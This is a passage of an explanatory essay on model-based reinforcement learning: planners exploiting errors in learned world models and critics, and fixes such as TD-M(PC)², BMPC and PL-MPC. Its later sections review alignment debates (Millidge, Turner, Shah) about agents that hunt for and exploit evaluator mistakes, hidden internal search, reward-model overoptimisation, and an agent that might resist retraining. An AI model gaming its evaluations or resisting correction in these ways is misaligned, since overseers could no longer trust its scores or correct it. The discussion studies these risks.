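The planner chose the actions in the stored data, but the target uses the value of the actor's action. If the actor would make the glancing push and the planner never does, no observed reward can correct the critic's estimate of that push.

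*TD-M(PC)²* measured the resulting errors by comparing the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the actor controlled the agent. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated by 15% on a hopping task with four action dimensions and by 231% on a dog task with 36. On two humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions, the errors were 746% and 2,159%.

Spieler and Behnke made a similar measurement on Dog Run, but the error was smaller and turned into an underestimate by the end of training.

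Planning ahead gives little protection from such errors. *TD-M(PC)²* derives a worst-case bound in which planning H steps ahead limits the effect of critic errors to γ^(H−1) times what it would be if the agent acted directly on the critic. With H = 3 and γ = 0.99, this guarantees a reduction of only 2%.

#### Three changes to the loop

*TD-M(PC)²* leaves the planner unchanged and penalizes the actor during training for actions that are unlikely under the planner's stored action distributions. The critic's targets then use actions closer to those in the data.

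*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, which trains the actor to imitate the planner instead of maximizing the critic's estimate. BMPC computes the critic's targets by running the current actor in the learned model for only one step, because longer rollouts would accumulate more error. On Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke measured returns of 358 for TD-MPC2 with its planner and 89 with its actor alone. BMPC achieved 678 with its planner and almost as much, 670, with its actor alone.

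PL-MPC, the method in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, modifies TD-M(PC)². Its critic targets cover three steps, using observed rewards where the stored sequence is long enough and model predictions for the rest. Its planner subtracts a penalty when critics disagree about the value at the end of a plan. The actor gets an extra imitation objective that gives more weight to actions from episodes with high real returns.

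*Beyond Policy Alignment* compares the methods on 13 simulated humanoid tasks, five of which appear here.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 |
| Sit, hard version | 744 | 576 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |

TD-M(PC)² did far better than TD-MPC2 on running and sliding, though the TD-MPC2 figures come from public logs with two million training steps rather than three million. PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and a lower one on five. Its large gain on the balancing task varied widely across training runs, with a standard deviation of 255.

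Removing one change at a time gave mixed results over three training runs. Without the three-step targets, PL-MPC's average return fell from 387 to 186 on the balancing task but rose from 466 to 530 on the hurdles. Without the penalty for disagreement, it fell on both tasks, to 206 and 296. The pessimistic planner therefore seems useful on both, but returns don't measure exploitation. More accurate values, better exploration or better imitation could each have produced these differences.

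### Imitating a planner's mistakes

Training an actor on a planner's choices, often called distillation, can pass on exploits that the actor's own training would never have led to. Imitation can also be much faster than learning from predicted value. Suppose the planner makes the glancing push 99% of the time and the actor currently makes it only 1% of the time. When training maximizes predicted value, the gradient that favors the push is

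0.01 × 0.99 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.005.

When the policy is trained to imitate the planner, the gradient is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If both objectives have equal weight, the first imitation update is about 200 times stronger than the first update from the other objective.

The actor's proposals can then lead the planner back to the exploit, and BMPC also bases its critic's targets on the actor's new behavior. Even after training on real failures has corrected the model, the actor's training data may still contain old plans. BMPC recomputes plans for only 20 samples in every ten updates, or about 0.8% of those it trains on. This saves a lot of computation, but many of the plans the actor imitates come from older versions of the model.

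Distilling a planner into an actor tends to dilute isolated exploits and preserve those that many states share. For example, the actor may be unable to tell ten similar angles apart. If the planner makes the mistaken glancing push at only one of them, imitation leaves the actor with about a 10% chance of making it at each angle. If the planner makes it at all ten, the actor learns to make it every time.

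Spieler and Behnke also found that an actor can do better than the planner it imitated. On eight Metaworld tasks, BMPC succeeded 58% of the time with its planner and 83% with its actor alone. Almost all of the 24 trained agents either always succeeded or always failed, so the difference corresponds to six agents. They did not determine why the planner failed, so we don't know whether the actor avoided exploiting model errors.

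Weighting imitation by real returns can partly filter out actions that exploit model errors. In PL-MPC, an action from an episode one standard deviation below the median return gets about a seventh as much weight as one from an episode equally far above it, so an exploit that ruins an episode has little influence. An exploit that lowers the return only slightly can still be imitated, because every action in a successful episode gets the same weight. BOOM, another method in the comparison, weights imitation by the critic's values instead, which could give more influence to actions the critic overrates.

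### Planners and policies under the same restriction

In principle, the restriction can make the two methods identical. The best restricted policy for one state is π(a) ∝ μ(a) · e^(Q(a)/β), and a planner can approximate it by sampling actions from μ and choosing among them with probabilities proportional to e^(Q(a)/β). If the policy network is large enough and its training reaches the optimum, both methods exploit the same errors equally often, even though one optimizes during training and the other at each decision.

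Spieler and Behnke's results allow a rough check of whether distance matters in practice. For each trained agent, they tested the actor alone, a planner that takes one gradient step from each of five actor proposals, and MPPI, which searches much more widely.

| Agent and tasks | Actor alone | Gradient planner | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, eight DeepMind Control tasks | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| TD-MPC2, eight Metaworld tasks | 38% | 62% | 67% |
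| BMPC, eight DeepMind Control tasks | 706 | 725 | 711 |
| BMPC, eight Metaworld tasks | 83% | 79% | 58% |

With TD-MPC2, moving further from the actor improved the results. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because MPPI had chosen the actions in TD-MPC2's training data, and those actions often differed from the actor's choices. In BMPC the actor imitates MPPI, and the wide search lost its advantage. Both results fit the idea that the method closest to the data does best, but they also fit a simpler account, in which planning helps a weak actor more than a strong one.

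Distance from the data is only part of the explanation. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, training the model on a planner's own plans brought the training data closer to those plans but helped on only one of three tasks. A model can also be wrong about behavior that is common in the data, and staying close to the data does not correct those errors.

Some differences remain even if both methods are equally close to the data on average. A policy's limit often applies to the average over training states, so the policy can move far from the data in a few states if it stays close in the rest. Suppose the average KL divergence over 100 equally common states may be at most 0.1. The policy could match μ in 99 states and have a divergence of 10 in the last, which is enough to always take an action that μ takes only once in 22,000 decisions. A planner with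 its own limit of 0.1 at every decision could not do this. A policy trained with a fixed β can't offset a large divergence in one state with small ones elsewhere either, so the form of the restriction matters more here than when the optimization happens.

A planner can check how unfamiliar its plan is in the state it has actually reached, whereas a frozen policy relies on the restriction it learned during training. But the planner optimizes against both the model and the penalty each time it acts, so it has new chances to find plans that the penalty wrongly treats as familiar. Sharing weights across states can still keep the policy from exploiting isolated errors, though the policy can keep using an exploit it has already learned after the model is repaired.

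The evidence that staying near the data helps is reasonably good for planners, particularly those that follow gradients. For trained policies, the evidence comes mostly from actors that learn alongside a planner, where a penalty that keeps the actor near the data also changes the critic and the planner's later plans. None of the experiments above measures how much real return a planner and a trained policy each lose when they share a model and a critic and stay equally close to the data.

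## The claim that trained policies are safer than planners

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that trained policies are safer than planners. They mostly have in mind systems far more capable than the robots and game players in the experiments above. But their argument depends partly on how far policy training and planning each move a system away from its earlier behavior, and the experiments provide some evidence about that.

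### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer works out an answer afresh in each situation, as a planner does. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers and then applies it. This category includes imitation and also reinforcement learning without planning. The argument runs roughly as follows:

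1. With enough computation, a direct optimizer's behavior can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before.
2. What an amortized optimizer does in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes. Current networks can't generalize accurately far outside their training data, so its behavior will probably stay close to earlier behavior.
3. Extra computation mostly helps an amortized optimizer model the solutions in its data more closely. If unsafe solutions are rare in the data, this should make it safer.
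4. Amortized optimizers are therefore less likely to gain abilities suddenly, and designers can shape them through the data as well as the reward. They are probably much safer overall.

In chess, a tree-search program can play extremely well with only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a trained policy has to learn from millions of games.

### What a longer search can reach

Unlike a chess program, which searches using the exact rules, a planner with a learned model relies on a trained network that generalizes imperfectly. A longer search brings its plan closer to the best one according to that network. In Jia and colleagues' Metaworld experiments, a larger CEM search changed the planner's behavior but did not clearly make it more capable.

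That matters because Millidge is mainly worried about a system that pursues a bad objective very well. A planner that exploits model errors gets less of what its objective rewards. Its bad predictions can still cause accidents, as when the simulated reactor exceeded its pressure limit. A more accurate model would prevent such accidents, but it would also make the planner better at pursuing its objective, even a harmful one. Exploiting model errors less is therefore safer only if the objective is acceptable.

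In reply to a comment, Millidge also points out that compounding prediction errors limit how far ahead a planner can usefully look. Unlimited computation doesn't remove this limit if the model stays the same.

### Where a policy's training targets come from

Millidge describes an amortized optimizer as learning from a dataset of situations and successful solutions. But an amortized network can be trained in two ways, as *Tutorial on amortized optimization* explains. Write ŷ(x) for the network's answer in situation x, y*(x) for a known solution, and f for the cost to minimize:

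regression loss = average over x of ‖ŷ(x) − y*(x)‖²

objective loss = average over x of f(ŷ(x))

The regression loss needs known solutions. Nguyen and colleagues' one-pass controller learned this way from demonstrations, so Millidge's description suits it well.

The objective loss requires only situations and a way to score answers. An actor trained in imagination uses this kind of loss, where f is the negative of the predicted return. The humanoid's behavior of waiting for a box to slide into its hand was amortized, but it was not learned from a dataset of successful solutions.

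Millidge acknowledges that reinforcement learning has no ready-made solutions to learn from and must use substitutes, but still counts it as amortized. DragonGod's commentary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023) adds that the function a network learns is usually the solution to an objective that some direct optimizer solved. When that optimizer is a planner, distillation can pass its exploitation of model errors on to the network.

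The argument is strongest for a frozen policy, meaning one that is no longer being trained. In an unfamiliar state, a frozen policy generalizes from the behavior it has already learned, while a planner can find a new plan that exploits a model error it hasn't encountered before. But freezing a policy only keeps its behavior close to what it was at the end of training, which may already be far from anything in the data.

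#### More computation and more data

One commenter on Millidge's post disputed the claim that extra computation goes into modeling the data better, arguing that developers would use it mainly to give the agent more experience. With unlimited experience, the data would include whatever a direct optimizer might have found, unless the exploration avoided it. Removing the unwanted outcomes from the data could then be as hard as keeping a search away from them. A world model strengthens this objection because it can generate millions of imagined rollouts without any real experience.

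Millidge also expects behavior in unfamiliar situations to be predictable from scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls as its size and data grow. Another commenter doubted this, because the laws are fitted on data like the training data and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet. Commenters also raised the over-optimization of reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) states that reinforcement learning from human feedback often produces policies that exploit a reward function's peculiarities.

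### Search inside a trained network

A policy might also learn to search internally, as Millidge grants in a postscript. For some problems, comparing options and choosing one is the best way to get the right answer, so training could produce a network that does this. Alignment researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer. If one formed unnoticed, people would overestimate how safe the system was.

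Millidge thinks a powerful search would be hard to fit into a single pass through current networks, because they have a fixed number of layers and no loops. A small actor has no room for a search as large as CEM's, though it might compare a few options. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a search requires. Another warned against assuming that a policy searches just because it seems to pursue a goal, since it can behave that way without searching.

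Searching over several passes is easier, because each pass can use what earlier ones produced. Millidge gives scratchpads and external memory as examples, and thinks that prompting a language model to reason step by step brings out a basic ability to plan. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers is therefore hard to classify as purely amortized.

The case for frozen policies would be weaker if they searched internally. To search, the network would need to predict and rate outcomes, and its predictions and ratings could both contain errors. It could then exploit a new error in a new state, as a planner can, and repairing the external world model would not correct that error. Researchers can't tell from a policy's returns whether it searches in this way, because learned habits can earn the same returns.

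### Systems that combine search and training

Most capable planners already rely on a trained policy or critic. Millidge gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example and expects, with considerable uncertainty, that future systems will also be hybrids that are mainly amortized.

In a later comment, Millidge wrote that most of the danger lies in such combinations rather than in scaling up pure generative models, which learn to reproduce their data. Millidge was replying to Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that try to maximize reward. Turner answered that direct optimization had not worked at scale, and that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was still extremely good without its tree search.

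Hybrids can also move far from earlier behavior in a series of modest steps, because each search stays close only to the policy it started from. Suppose a policy takes an overrated action once in a million decisions. A search that samples 100 actions from the policy and keeps the best-scoring one will choose it about once in 10,000 decisions. If the policy learns to imitate the search exactly and the process repeats, the frequency rises to 1% after the second round and 63% after the third. New data, a penalty for leaving the original behavior, or a limit on the number of rounds could stop this.

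### Turner's argument about evaluations

In 2022 Turner made a related argument about designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds, and they build an actor whose goal is to find plans the grader rates highly. A plan that the grader rates highly by mistake serves this goal as well as one that makes diamonds, and perhaps better. The actor then has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, even though its training went as intended.

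Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about doing what she would judge to be hard work, so he gains by deceiving her. The other cares about working hard. He can still misjudge a plan and choose badly, but he has no reason to look for plans that he will misjudge.

Turner objects to agents whose main aim is a high evaluation, and to any scheme that requires people to evaluate correctly every plan a capable AI could devise. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a single badly overrated plan could ruin the result. He doesn't object to planning itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is not, in his sense, optimizing for the evaluation. He also doesn't object to grading an agent's behavior during training, which may produce an agent that cares about diamonds.

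CEM's failures on Metaworld show that part of this problem can arise without any motive to deceive. In that setting, a planner that uses predicted return Ĵ as its best estimate of real return J picks the same plan as one whose objective is Ĵ itself.

The two aims lead to different behavior only when an agent can influence its own predictions. Such an agent has a reason to test its model and correct the errors if it aims for a high J, but to leave favorable errors alone or create more if it aims for a high Ĵ. The planners in these experiments couldn't make that choice. Tran and Yu's gate made their planner more cautious about its predictions, but the researchers added the gate themselves.

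### The reply that the problem returns

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that an agent searching for highly rated plans may find the evaluator's errors, but he questioned whether Turner's alternative avoids the problem. People would still have to instill the right values, usually by rewarding behavior they judge to be good. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training, the agent may come to value pictures. A child might likewise learn to value challenging work instead of a good education, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

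On this view, the conflict remains when the human and the AI are considered together. People try to make the AI's values match their own, while the AI looks for whatever scores well on the values it actually has, including things people would rate poorly. A simple parallel is a frozen actor that keeps the exploits it learned from a faulty model.

Shah also doubted that considering only two or three plans is safer in itself, because the process that generates them may already favor bad ones. The Metaworld results partly support this doubt, since where the plans came from mattered more than how many there were.

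Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. An agent that cares about diamonds in a slightly unusual way would still make diamonds, while one large evaluation error could completely mislead an agent that seeks high evaluations. He added that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of. An agent rewarded for high evaluations may learn to study its evaluator, but one rewarded for making diamonds would have little reason to do so. The MuZero experiments give limited support to the idea that it matters which plans an agent thinks of, but they don't show that agents acquire the values Turner hopes for.

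Another commenter argued that Turner's approach needs fewer things to go right. Designers who want an agent to aim for high evaluations must give it that aim and also build an evaluator that withstands its search, whereas designers who want it to aim for diamonds only have to give it the right aim. Shah answered that both approaches depend on judging plans accurately, because a mistake during training can instill the wrong aim. He conceded that instilling values might require less accuracy than building an evaluator that a capable agent can't fool.

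Shah and the commenter agreed that neither approach was obviously better. The commenter still preferred instilling values. Shah, if forced to choose, leaned toward agents guided by evaluations for tasks where people don't yet know exactly what they want. Such an agent can change its behavior when the evaluation changes, much as a planner can use a repaired model at its next decision. An agent with fixed values might need retraining and might resist it.

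### What facts about exploitation can settle

Experiments on model exploitation can measure how often a search selects a plan because of an evaluator's error, and whether a trained policy stays near its data. They can also test whether restricting the proposals helps, and how quickly a repair changes the agent's behavior. Existing results already count against the idea that trained policies stay near their data whatever their training objective.

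A trained policy can pursue the wrong goal without exploiting any error in a learned model. A commenter gave the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that learns to seek the coin and one that learns to go right will earn the same return. A perfect world model of those levels would predict that return correctly for both policies, so neither would be exploiting a model error. If someone then moves the coin, the agent that learned to go right may run past it.

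Even a planner with a perfect model may have a harmful objective, and an agent with good values can still do harm if it makes a mistaken prediction. To decide whether trained policies are safer overall, researchers would also need to know which values training produces, and whether those values still lead to acceptable behavior when the agent becomes more capable or meets new situations.
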